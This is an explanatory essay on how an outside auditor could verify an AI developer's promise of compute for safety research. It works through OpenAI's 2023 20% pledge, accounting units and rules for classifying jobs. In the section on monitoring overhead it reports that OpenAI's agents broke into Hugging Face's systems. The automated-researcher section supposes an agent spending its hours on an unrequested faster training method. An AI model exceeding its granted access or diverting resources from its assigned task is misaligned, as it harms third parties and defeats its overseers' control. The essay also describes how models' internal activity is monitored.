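# Verifying how much computing power an AI developer gives to safety research

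## OpenAI's 20% pledge and what proof of it would have required

Training a large AI model, running it for customers and doing research on it all take computing power, or compute. Compute is expensive and usually scarce inside an AI company, so how the company divides it among its teams gives a fairly good idea of its priorities. AI developers have sometimes promised a share of their compute to safety research, meaning work on keeping AI systems from doing harm. The best-known promise came in July 2023, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledged 20%. No outsider has been able to check whether OpenAI kept its word, because outsiders had no access to the records and people still disagree about what it promised.

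### What OpenAI promised

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The team had four years to work out how to do this for superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote in the opening lines of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Read on their own, those lines suggest that the team would get the 20%.

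The body of the announcement words the pledge differently, saying the compute will go "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI calls the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expects many teams to contribute, including those that scale methods up and deploy them. Under this wording, any team working on the problem may use the compute. The announcement also suggests that the 20% excludes existing safety work. Near the end, it says the new team's work is "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. That sentence is about the team rather than the compute, but it is hard to see why OpenAI would have set the new effort apart from its existing safety work if the 20% was meant to cover both.

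Leike combined the versions of the pledge in an interview published three weeks after the announcement. He told Filan (2023), in *24*, the twenty-fourth episode of the podcast AXRP, that the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He was more definite with Wiblin on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". Superalignment might develop a method, and another team that was good at scaling might then use much of the compute on it. He also said that fixing jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and monitoring for abuse were important and had to continue, but belonged to the ChatGPT product. By the end of that summer, a careful listener to both interviews could have pieced together a fairly clear promise that 20% would go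 to aligning future superintelligent systems, whichever team did the work, and that work on the safety of current products would not count toward it.

The word "secured" also needs explaining. An AI company's compute consists mostly of accelerators, which are chips built for AI work. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A developer's fleet is all the accelerators it owns or rents. Leike told Wiblin that the 20% referred to everything OpenAI had access to at that moment plus everything it had already put in purchase orders for. The total therefore included chips that had not arrived yet, but not chips that OpenAI ordered later, in 2024 for example. Wiblin raised a listener's concern with Leike that if compute grows every year, 20% of the July 2023 total could end up small compared with everything OpenAI has later.

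Leike answered that people should compare the pledge with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, not with its spending on capabilities, the work of making models more able. By that comparison, he said, the pledge was "not just like a 3x, but a lot more than that". That may be true, but OpenAI had not published its earlier alignment spending, so a listener could not check the increase any better than the 20% share.

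People soon dropped the qualification "secured to date". In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin described OpenAI as giving "over 20% of their computational resources", with no date attached. Some readers at the time thought "over the next four years" described which compute OpenAI was pledging, not when it would use it, and concluded that OpenAI meant a fifth of all the compute it would have until 2027.

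### What insiders told Fortune and the New Yorker

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people, and Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune magazine a few days later, was the first detailed account from inside and drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team received its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budgets, which were reassessed every quarter, with no separate allocation for the pledge. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute. Leadership routinely turned down the team's flex requests, the sources said, although its total compute never came close to 20%. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research,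 delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. One disputed this and said the team had been short of compute from the start. The disagreement matters for judging OpenAI's motive, because the majority's account links the loss of compute to the loss of Sutskever's backing, while the other implies that OpenAI never began to deliver. All the sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

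The sources were all anonymous, so readers cannot tell who had a grievance or who had seen which budget. A researcher on the team would know at first hand that a request for compute had failed, but few researchers would know the size of the whole fleet. If the shortfall was as large as they described, though, they could have noticed it without an exact total. The more serious limit is that their evidence concerns one team, while the body of the announcement pledged the compute to a problem that other teams might also have worked on.

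One source added that the team never received any clear way of calculating the 20%. It might mean "20% each year for four years", or "5% a year for four years", or 1% or 2% for the first three years with the bulk in the fourth. These readings give very different amounts of computing power. The usual unit for such calculations is the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator set aside for one hour, whether or not it is in use. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100,000 accelerators in July 2023 (an invented figure). A year has 8,760 hours, so these chips would supply 876 million accelerator-hours a year. Suppose too that the number of accelerators doubles every year, reaching 800,000 in the fourth.

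| Reading of the pledge | Accelerator-hours for safety over four years | Share of all compute in those years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the whole fleet each year, new chips included | 2,628 million | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 chips each year | 701 million | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 chips each year | 175 million | 1.3% |
| 1% or 2% of the July 2023 chips for three years, the rest of the 20% in the fourth | 175 million | 1.3% |

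The most and least generous readings of the pledge differ by a factor of fifteen. Leike's explanation of "secured" rules out only the most generous one.

Some of Leike's statements in 2023 support the back-loaded reading, even though it seems legalistic. He told Wiblin that none of the existing alignment methods was ready to run at scale. The heaviest use of compute would come later, once OpenAI had an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research itself, and could run it in great quantity. A plan like that would use little compute at first. But OpenAI's refusals of the team's requests for more compute fit badly with such a plan. A team saving its compute for the fourth year wouldn't keep asking for more in the first, and one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute had stymied the team's more ambitious ideas.

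No figure for the team's share of OpenAI's computing power came out until April 2026, when the New Yorker published an article on Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to a summary of the article in the trade publication Tech Brew, the team got only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Farrow and Marantz discussed the article with the law professor Kate Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), an episode of the Lawfare podcast whose subjects included the alignment problems at OpenAI.

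The age of the hardware matters because an accelerator-hour counts the same on any chip. If an older chip does a third of the work of a new one in an hour, a team with 2% of the accelerator-hours, all on old chips, has well under 2% of the computing power. A share of 1% to 2% is far below both 20% and 5%, but it is also what the back-loaded reading would allow in the first three years. The four years run until July 2027, so on that reading OpenAI could still say that most of the computing power was still to come.

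### The reply to the senators

In July 2024 five U.S. senators, with Brian Schatz as first signatory, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (U.S. Senate, 2024). They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If it did, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research.

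The senators cited the original announcement in a footnote, but their question loosened its terms by omitting "secured to date" and changing "superintelligence alignment" to "AI safety". OpenAI also had to state a percentage only if it answered no, which made the question easier to answer.

OpenAI answered yes, and NDTV, an Indian news outlet, reported that it had promised to continue allocating 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI's own wording was narrower, applying the 20% to the computing resources it "had secured" by July 2023. The company added that it had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. It gave no figure for what it had spent so far. On 1 August Altman posted that, "as we said last july", OpenAI had committed at least 20% "to safety efforts across the entire company".

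Critics objected that OpenAI had not said this in July 2023, and they were about half right. The record supports OpenAI on the point about the team. OpenAI said in the body of the announcement that it expected contributions from many teams, and Leike told Wiblin much the same at the time, long before the dispute. But the record contradicts the company on what kind of work counts. In 2023 the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI listed the safety of current models separately. By August 2024 the commitment covered "safety efforts" in general, which could include testing the next ChatGPT model before release, and any company with a large product has to do a good deal of such testing anyway.

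This shift was also convenient because the work OpenAI was expanding now counted as safety work. After Leike's resignation, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had set out an approach to safety that, as Kahn described it, put much more weight on testing the models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. The defence that other teams were doing the superintelligence work also looks weaker after the New Yorker's inquiries. Tech Brew reports that when the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the risk that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One offhand remark is thin evidence, but it bears on whether other teams were doing that work.

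### Three things an auditor would have had to find out

Suppose OpenAI had wanted to end the argument and had invited in an outside auditor with no stake in the answer. (Technical papers call the auditor the verifier and the developer under audit the prover.) The auditor would have had to calculate what share of the fleet's accelerator-hours went to safety research. To do so, it would have needed to find out how large the fleet was, which jobs used it, and which of those jobs were safety research.

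Of the three matters, the size of the fleet is the most routine to check. For the 2023 pledge, the auditor would need an inventory as of 5 July 2023 of the chips OpenAI owned, rented and had on order. Purchases, rentals and orders all leave records, and the seller or landlord holds copies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, puts the share of the most advanced AI chips made by a single manufacturer, TSMC, at about 90%. An auditor could detect an understated fleet by comparing the developer's records with those of its suppliers. Before the count began, there would need to be written rules on matters such as whether a chip counts from order or delivery, and whether an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one.

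Finding out what the chips did requires a compute ledger, a full list of the jobs they ran and the time they stood idle. A job is a piece of work, such as an experiment, with a start, an end and a number of chips, called accelerators. The accelerators are wired together in large groups called clusters so that many can work on one task. Researchers submit jobs to a scheduler, software that assigns accelerators to each job and records the assignment. A job that holds 512 accelerators for ten hours uses 5,120 accelerator-hours.

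A ledger is useful because the hours it records must add up to the fleet's total. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators has 216 million accelerator-hours in a 90-day quarter. If recorded jobs and idle time come to 180 million, a sixth of the hours are missing, and the auditor can ask how they were used.

With a ledger, the auditor could have tested most of what Kahn's sources alleged. The quarterly budgets, flex requests and refusals would presumably have left messages and documents, and the scheduler would have recorded what the team ran. A team can use more or less compute than its budget, and when OpenAI said in 2023 that it was "dedicating" compute, it could have meant either the amount budgeted or the amount used.

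The developer runs the scheduler, however, and could edit its records. An attestation is harder to fake because it is a statement about a machine's identity and software, signed with a key held in the machine's hardware. With enough attestations, an auditor can rely less on the developer's word about which machines exist and what they ran.

None of this evidence settles whether a job was safety research. Superalignment's best-known result was a December 2023 paper in which, as Kahn sums it up, the researchers got a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. In computing terms, an experiment like that consists of training a model on data, as does most of an AI company's work. It was safety research because of the question the researchers were asking, so someone who looked only at the chips, the software and the length of the job would have a hard time telling it from product work.

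Leike expected this overlap to grow. He told Filan that he sorted the tasks of an automated alignment researcher into two buckets. The first held the engineering that people would do even if they only wanted more capable models, which included implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second held work specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve human oversight of AI. Both are part of the alignment effort, but the computing in the first bucket is the same as in capability research. Leike also granted that a system good enough to take over alignment research could run experiments on making training more efficient, which would help OpenAI build stronger models sooner. An auditor might therefore confirm that a certain model ran on certain chips for a month and still not know whether to count that month as safety research, because the answer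 would depend on what people had asked the model to do.

The share of computing power credited to safety depends on which work counts. Suppose the Superalignment team used 2% of the accelerator-hours, other teams used 3% on aligning superintelligence, and a further 16% went to testing current products and training them to behave well. The developer delivered 2% if the pledge was to the team, 5% if it was to aligning superintelligence, and 21% if it was to safety across the company. Only the last figure meets the 20% pledge. All three come from the same accurate records, so better record-keeping would not settle the question. That would require a written rule, agreed in advance, for what counts as a safety workload. Altman's remark to the New Yorker, quoted by Tech Brew, that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects" gives an idea of how much work might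 be disputed.

### Why tools made for treaties fit only in part

Much of the technical work that an auditor could borrow was designed for agreements between states, such as a treaty under which no country trains an AI model above a certain size. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and its main concern is an arms race between major powers. Compute appeals to treaty designers because it is physical. A rival can copy data and algorithms unnoticed, but large data centres are hard to hide, and chips can be counted.

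Someone cheating on a treaty that bans certain training runs wants inspectors to see less computing than there is, or to mistake a banned run for a harmless one. A developer that overstates its safety research has no forbidden work to hide, but it wants the auditor to overestimate the computing used for that research or underestimate the total, because either error makes the safety share look larger.

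A developer that gives safety 5% of the time on its 100,000 accelerators could falsely report 20% in several ways. It could label another 15,000 accelerators' worth of product research as safety. It could run pointless jobs on 15,000 otherwise idle accelerators and call those safety. Or it could leave 75,000 accelerators out of the total, since 5,000 out of 25,000 is 20%. Combining methods makes each lie smaller. For example, relabeling only 5,000 accelerators' worth of work and omitting half of the fleet also gives 20%.

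Treaty verification tools work well against undeclared chips, because hiding chips can both conceal a banned training run and inflate a safety percentage by shrinking the reported total. The Board warns that a developer could get around some hardware checks by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. It suggests that companies renting out compute should confirm what developers declare, which would help in both cases. Unlike a treaty violator, a developer reporting a safety percentage can also leave chips out openly, by defining the total as "research compute" and so excluding every accelerator that serves customers. That definition may be reasonable, but the public should know about it before hearing the percentage.

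A developer could also inflate its safety total by running pointless jobs. Tools that check whether a machine ran what its owner says it ran are of little use here, because the machine did run the job. The main deterrent is cost. Running 15,000 accelerators for a year comes to about 131 million accelerator-hours, or some $260 million at an assumed price of two dollars an hour. On chips that would otherwise have stood idle, though, the extra cost is little more than the electricity, so an auditor should look closely at safety jobs that cluster when demand is low and are never written up.

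The treaty tools are weakest against relabelling, which takes a developer no effort. The Board thinks people can verify, today or in the near future, properties such as the amount of compute and its allocation to training or to inference, which means running a model after its training. Training and inference differ physically, for example in the traffic between chips, but safety research and capability research do not. The Board discusses power meters and bandwidth monitors that engineers could fit to existing hardware, and notes that these cannot verify internal information about the computation. Even with a perfect instrument that could, the auditor would learn only which program ran. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the ratings steer its further training. Leike described it to Wiblin as the way companies align today's language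 models. It is also a large part of how OpenAI turns a raw model into a product that people will pay for, so a developer could enter the same job under either heading without changing the code.

Auditing a company's pledge is in one respect easier than verifying an agreement between rival states. The Board ties its hardest technical demands, such as chips that can detect and respond to tampering, to settings without cooperative access and trust, such as those between geopolitical rivals. The experts it cites range from those who think hardware verification between states could be in production within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to those who think it impossible. A company that has volunteered a pledge can let an auditor enter its building, read its contracts and question its staff. It may still want to protect its trade secrets, but the auditor doesn't have the resources of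 a foreign intelligence service.

Staff may be the most useful of these, since the person who submitted a job usually knows what it was for. The Board lists four ways of verifying what developers do: whistleblower protection, audits, software and hardware. Of the four, only whistleblowing produced any information in OpenAI's case, and the whistleblowers were poorly protected. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, which at the time made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. The senators asked about those agreements in the same letter, and according to NDTV, OpenAI replied that it would not enforce them unless the promise not to disparage was mutual.

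## Writing a compute claim that an auditor can test

An auditor with all of OpenAI's records might still have been unable to tell whether the company kept its 2023 pledge, because the wording did not define the total computing power or the kind of work that counted. To make a pledge testable, a developer could promise that from 1 January to 31 March 2027, at least 10% of the accelerator-hours on all the chips it owns or rents will go to safety workloads. It would attach a table for weighting the hours by chip type and a rule for which jobs qualify. Each of these details removes a way to raise the percentage without doing more safety research.

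An invented developer shows how much the phrases matter. It has 100,000 accelerators, which supply 216 million accelerator-hours over those 90 days, and its compute ledger divides them like this:

| Use | Accelerator-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Customer service | 100 |
| Training of product models | 60 |
| General research | 30 |
| Safety team's jobs | 4 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2 |
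| Safety training of products | 6 |
| Monitoring | 8 |
| Idle or failed | 6 |
| Total | 216 |

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems. Safety training teaches the product to refuse requests for such help, among other things. Monitoring uses software to track what models do.

The safety team's own jobs account for 1.9% of the fleet's hours. All four safety items together account for 20 million hours, or 9.3%. If the developer leaves customer service and idle time out of the total, the same 20 million hours are 18.2% of the remaining 110 million.

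Published figures can give safety's share of research and development compute rather than of all compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes compute allocation among three measurements the public should have. The company put safety work at about 6% of its compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development took half of all Anthropic's compute (an invented proportion), safety work would take 3% of the whole. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) ask developers to publish every category, including compute used to serve customers and idle chips, so that readers can choose which total to use.

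### Units and weights

Accelerator-hours have a practical advantage over other units because the scheduler already records them and they have to add up to the fleet's total. Their weakness is that an hour counts the same whether the chip is heavily used or waiting for data.

Counting arithmetic operations avoids that weakness. Lawmakers like the unit because the number of operations in a training run helps predict how capable the resulting model will be, and a U.S. export rule of January 2025 set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The unit works less well for measuring a share of the fleet. Suppose a large training run gets 40% of the operations its chips could in theory perform, while a small experiment on a model's internals gets 10%. Per chip-hour, the training run would count four times as much, although both jobs kept the chips from everyone else. The auditor would also lose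 the check on the total, since nobody knows in advance how many operations a fleet will perform in a quarter.

Cost is the third candidate. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) explains that cost captures things compute misses. Human-written data is expensive but takes no computing, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. A developer can also see exactly what it paid an outside company to run a model, though it may not know how much computing that took. The paper is about laws that apply only to models above a certain size, and it recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute so that a developer cannot avoid the law by shifting from one to the other.

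The same reasoning applies to a safety pledge. A team that spends a year paying experts to write test questions will use few accelerator-hours, so that unit would miss most of its work. Cost would capture the work, but prices depend on contracts, and a developer that gets chips cheaply from a partner could value the same hour in several ways. The two units are also easy to confuse. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, settles on 25% partly because safety takes 20% to 30% of the capital cost of many nuclear plants, which is a share of money, not computing. For a promise about compute, accelerator-hours seem the best main unit, with cost published beside them.

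Those hours still need to be weighted, because chips differ so much in performance. Analysts usually convert them to H100-equivalents, which express a chip's performance as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts chips from five makers on that scale. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that Nvidia's newer B300 already brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth. But developers keep their H100s when newer chips arrive, so fleets are likely to stay mixed for a while.

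Suppose that half of the invented developer's chips are H100s and half are a newer type with a weight of three. The fleet then supplies 432 million weighted hours. The safety team's share falls from 1.9% to 0.9% if it ran its 4 million hours on the old chips, and rises to 2.8% if it used the new ones. The New Yorker alluded to this difference in its remark about old hardware at OpenAI.

The ratios for converting between chips are somewhat debatable. A newer chip may be three times as fast at arithmetic but only twice as fast at moving data in and out of memory, and which figure matters depends on the job. Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish their conversion ratios. A developer should also set them before the reporting period starts, because afterwards it will know which ratios make its figures look best.

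### The period, the fleet and the labels

A developer can easily manipulate a compute claim that covers a short period. In one week the invented fleet supplies 16.8 million hours. If the safety team ran its whole quarter's work in that week, its share would be 24%, and the developer could publish that week's figure and omit the other twelve. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its July week in this way, but a figure for a single week can't rule it out. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks covering the previous two weeks, so that the developer can't choose which weeks to report.

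A promise that runs for years also needs a minimum for each quarter or year. Without one, the developer can keep saying that most of the compute is still to come, as OpenAI could about its pledge. A developer with good reasons to start low can set a minimum that rises over time.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives some theoretical support for starting early instead. It models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers while safety knowledge builds up and lowers later risk. In the baseline version, safety compute taken from customer service is best spent early, and it cuts an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%. Since the 75% is not a forecast, the result is more useful for deciding when to spend safety compute than for estimating how safe anyone would be.

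The claim should define the fleet as all the compute the developer uses, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes use from ownership because some of the largest developers rent most of their capacity from other companies. Casper and colleagues go further and would count everything a developer spends on a project, including work it buys from partners, abandoned versions of a model and the training of any "teacher" model whose answers help to train a later one. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported direct development costs of under $6 million left out its teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. They also object to the accounting guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because these would let developers leave out discarded branches of development.

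A developer would be tempted to raise its safety share by leaving out discarded product runs while keeping discarded safety experiments, so failed jobs should get the same treatment whatever their purpose. Casper and colleagues do exempt the computing behind open models and datasets that a developer downloads for free, reasoning that nobody could trace it. A safety claim can also leave this computing out because it never ran on the developer's fleet.

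Restricting a claim to certain models is risky too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2% in the week after the company tightened security rules on Astra, then an unreleased model, in August 2026. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and compute for other classes of model rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A developer could similarly keep a promise about its most advanced model by moving its ordinary research to the next model down.

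Somebody then has to label the jobs. The researcher who submits a job knows best what it is for, but may have a reason to mislabel it if the company is short of its target. A reasonable rule would require the researcher to choose a label at submission, require a dated record of any later change, and count unlabelled jobs as not safety. Casper and colleagues want developers to write an itemised report, with a justification an auditor can check for each activity they exempt as risk reduction. They accept estimates where exact figures are unavailable, as long as the report explains them. Justifying each of hundreds of thousands of jobs would be impractical, but developers could manage a justification for each project and each very large job. An auditor can then review individual jobs against the rule.

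They also ask for regular updates to the standards, since AI methods change quickly. A developer that updates its safety rule should do so between periods and recalculate the last period under the new rule, so that readers can see how much of any rise came from the change.

### Counting by team, by purpose or by output

The easiest rule to audit counts every job the safety team runs. The scheduler records which account submitted each job, so the auditor needs only a list of the team's members. In the invented ledger, this rule puts safety's share at 1.9%. The rule misses safety work done by other teams, and OpenAI said in 2023 that it expected such work. A developer could also raise the figure by reorganising. If the group that trains the product to behave well moved under the head of safety, another 6 million hours would count even though the work hadn't changed.

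Counting compute by its stated purpose includes safety work wherever it happens, and researchers already write statements of this kind. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering what goes on inside language models, has an appendix with a completed questionnaire about its own work. The questionnaire asks how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and the paper answers that it "mainly improves transparency and control". It also concedes that the work could do harm by making people less worried about deceptive AI and so encouraging developers to race. These answers are more candid than most corporate labels would be, but they are self-assessments, and a researcher at a company that had publicly promised 20% of its compute to safety would be under more pressure when filling in the form.

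OpenAI has sorted real jobs in this way. It reports in *Research acceleration* that, between 20 July and 6 August 2026, the majority of Astra-class training experiments, measured by the chips they used, were "intended to test the implementation of safety and security improvements". This is close to what an auditor would need. But "majority" could mean 51% or 95%, and the label depends on what the experiments were intended to do, so an auditor would want to know whether any of the resulting models became products.

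Under a third rule, compute counts only if it led to a result, such as a published method, a report, or a model that behaves measurably better. This excludes pointless jobs, which produce nothing, but also the many good experiments that fail. A team that got credit only for results would soon stop trying anything risky. The auditor would also have to wait months or years to finish the count.

The rules give different answers for the jobs that are hardest to place.

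| Job | By team | By stated purpose | By output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Depends on where the company puts the training group | The part the developer says is for safety | Only if safety improves by more than general ability explains |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Yes, if the safety team runs it | Yes | Yes, once there is a report |
| Interpretability (studying a model's inner workings) | Yes, if the safety team runs it | Yes | Only if it finds something |
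| Monitoring of deployed agents | Often no, since engineers run it | Yes for safety, doubtful for research | Yes, if it catches misbehaviour |
| Automated researcher | Depends on who started it | Depends on its instructions | Depends on what it finds |

Stated purpose is probably the best of the three bases for classifying compute, with the team used for a first sort and the output used later to check the largest projects. But it gives the developer the most room to slightly misrepresent its work, so it needs advance rulings on how to classify difficult jobs.

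### Preference training, evaluations and interpretability

Preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes a chatbot both more polite and more useful. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how well the usual safety measures separate these two effects. They used principal component analysis to combine each of 26 chat models' results on a dozen ability tests, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score. This score was the weighted sum of the results that varied most across the models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that models ranked higher on one tend to rank lower on the other.

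The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench, a common test of how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with the capability score, so it measured ability about as much as the ability tests did. The correlation with the capability score was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 77.7% and 88.8% for two tests used in research on overseeing very capable models. It was −66.8% for a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, because more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

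The models tested were from 2024, so the exact numbers will have changed. The result means that a developer can't show that preference training was safety work by pointing to a better MT-Bench score, since a bigger model would also have scored better. It doesn't show that such training is useless for safety. Ren's correlations compare different models, whereas an auditor wants to know what one job did to one model. The paper's example is the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, the score follows accuracy almost perfectly, with a correlation of 95.5%, but it may well isolate the match between confidence and accuracy when used to compare methods on a single model. The auditor should therefore ask for tests of both ability and safety on the same model before and after the job.

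The claim also needs a rule for jobs that mix safety and product work. Casper and colleagues give fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests as an example of work done strictly to reduce risk, but a developer may teach refusals and better coding in the same run. In the invented ledger, product models take 66 million hours of training, of which 6 million are for safety. If a run with any safety data could be counted entirely as safety, the developer might claim all 66 million hours, raising its safety share from 9.3% to 37%. The rule has to divide such runs, for instance by the share of training examples included for safety, and count the rest as product work.

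Dangerous-capability evaluations are simpler. Casper and colleagues also list testing for national security risks among the activities a developer may exempt. But the word "evaluation" is too broad by itself, because developers test their models constantly, mostly to see whether they have improved. Dean and Larsen therefore count evaluations as part of the company's internal use of its models, which they divide into capabilities and safety. A test of hacking skill belongs with safety if its result can delay or change a release, but it looks more like product development if the developer uses it as a target for the next round of training.

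Interpretability usually takes little compute, so a mistake about it matters little. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) treats any activity that needs little compute as negligible. An auditor could do the same and argue only about the large jobs. But interpretability work can grow. For example, detectors that read a model's internal activity began as a research subject, and OpenAI now runs them on a large scale.

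### OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead

Those detectors are part of the monitoring that OpenAI announced after its agents broke into the systems of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) it produces, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", but says it varies considerably by workload.

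The new 20% figure measures something different from the 2023 pledge, though the numbers match and some readers will have connected the two. It is the extra compute that monitoring adds to the work it covers. That work is reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as one called Sol use tools and, since 7 August, all use of Astra with tools. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) correctly reports the figure as an addition to the compute used by the covered work, though its headline is easier to misread. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) calls it an extra 20% burden on "aspects of training", which is less precise but also doesn't describe a share of the company's total compute.

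In the invented ledger, 8 million hours of monitoring at that rate would cover 40 million hours of inference. The monitoring equals 20% of the hours it covers but only 3.7% of the fleet's total. At this rate, its share of the fleet could never exceed 16.7%, because even if it covered every other job, each 100 hours of work would add 20 hours of monitoring, or 20 out of 120.

Whether those hours count depends on what the developer promised. They would fit a pledge to "safety efforts" but would hardly fit one to research on aligning superintelligence, because most of them go to watching models rather than learning anything new about them. Monitoring hours also grow automatically with the amount of work monitored. Every five extra hours of monitored inference add one hour of monitoring, so a developer could raise its safety hours by starting a large new run to make its models more capable. A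 sensible rule would list monitoring separately in the ledger, as Dean and Larsen do with classifiers that look for misuse, and would not count it toward a research target.

### Automated researchers

One reason OpenAI gives in *Research acceleration* for building an automated AI researcher is that it "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The amount of compute used for automated research is no longer small. Anthropic estimates that AI-led research and development took about 12% of its research compute in the July week, twice the share that went to safety work.

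OpenAI has classified what its researchers' agents do, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The scheme helps show how the work is changing, but it can't separate safety research from capabilities research, because both go through the same steps.

The request that started the chain does separate them. Dean and Larsen propose that the log entry for each research job should point to the agent that started it and to any further jobs and agents it starts. An auditor could then follow a job back through several layers of agents to a person and read what that person asked for. If someone asked for better ways to catch a model lying, the agent's own computing and the experiments it launched would count as safety. But if the agent decided that it first needed a faster training method and spent most of its hours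 on that, those hours should not count, because the method will serve the whole company.

The compute used to train the agent is harder to classify. The stricter approach is to leave it out and count only the hours the agent spends on safety work. A developer might instead claim a share of the training compute in proportion to the agent's later use on safety work, but it would almost certainly have trained the agent anyway, and the auditor would have to guess how the agent will be used.

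### Work that makes models both safer and more capable

The argument against counting dual-purpose work is that a company already has commercial reasons to do anything that improves its product. If such work counts, the company can keep its pledge without changing what it does. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that safety researchers should improve the balance between safety and capabilities while affecting capabilities as little as possible, since capabilities research is "obviously not neglected". Ren and colleagues call presenting general improvements as safety progress "safetywashing", and want safety research to be defined by goals that tests can separate from general ability.

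Gan adds an economic argument. Among the rules tested in the model, a lab loses little by committing to a fixed share before it knows how well safety research will work, unless safety work also advances capability. Companies tend to make early, fixed pledges, and on this analysis those pledges are a good idea mainly if the work that counts toward them doesn't speed up capability.

The proposals for slowing AI development have the strictest classification rules. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield would rather classify harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that advances capabilities, and they are prepared to drop the exemption for narrow safety work if it proves too hard to judge. These proposals aim to limit capabilities research rather than set a minimum for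 safety research, but for both purposes it is more cautious to count a doubtful job as capabilities.

A strict rule, however, may exclude some of the most important safety work. Ren and colleagues set out the arguments for this work before criticising them. One is that people will need ways to supervise systems that know more than they do, and research on this will also produce better training signals, which make models more capable. Another is that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations when its good behaviour does not, so work on behaviour is needed even if the two have risen together so far. Ren and colleagues consider such verbal arguments unreliable, and they are right that the arguments don't show that any particular project helps. But they also argue that the tests measure the wrong thing, so a poor score doesn't show that a project fails to help.

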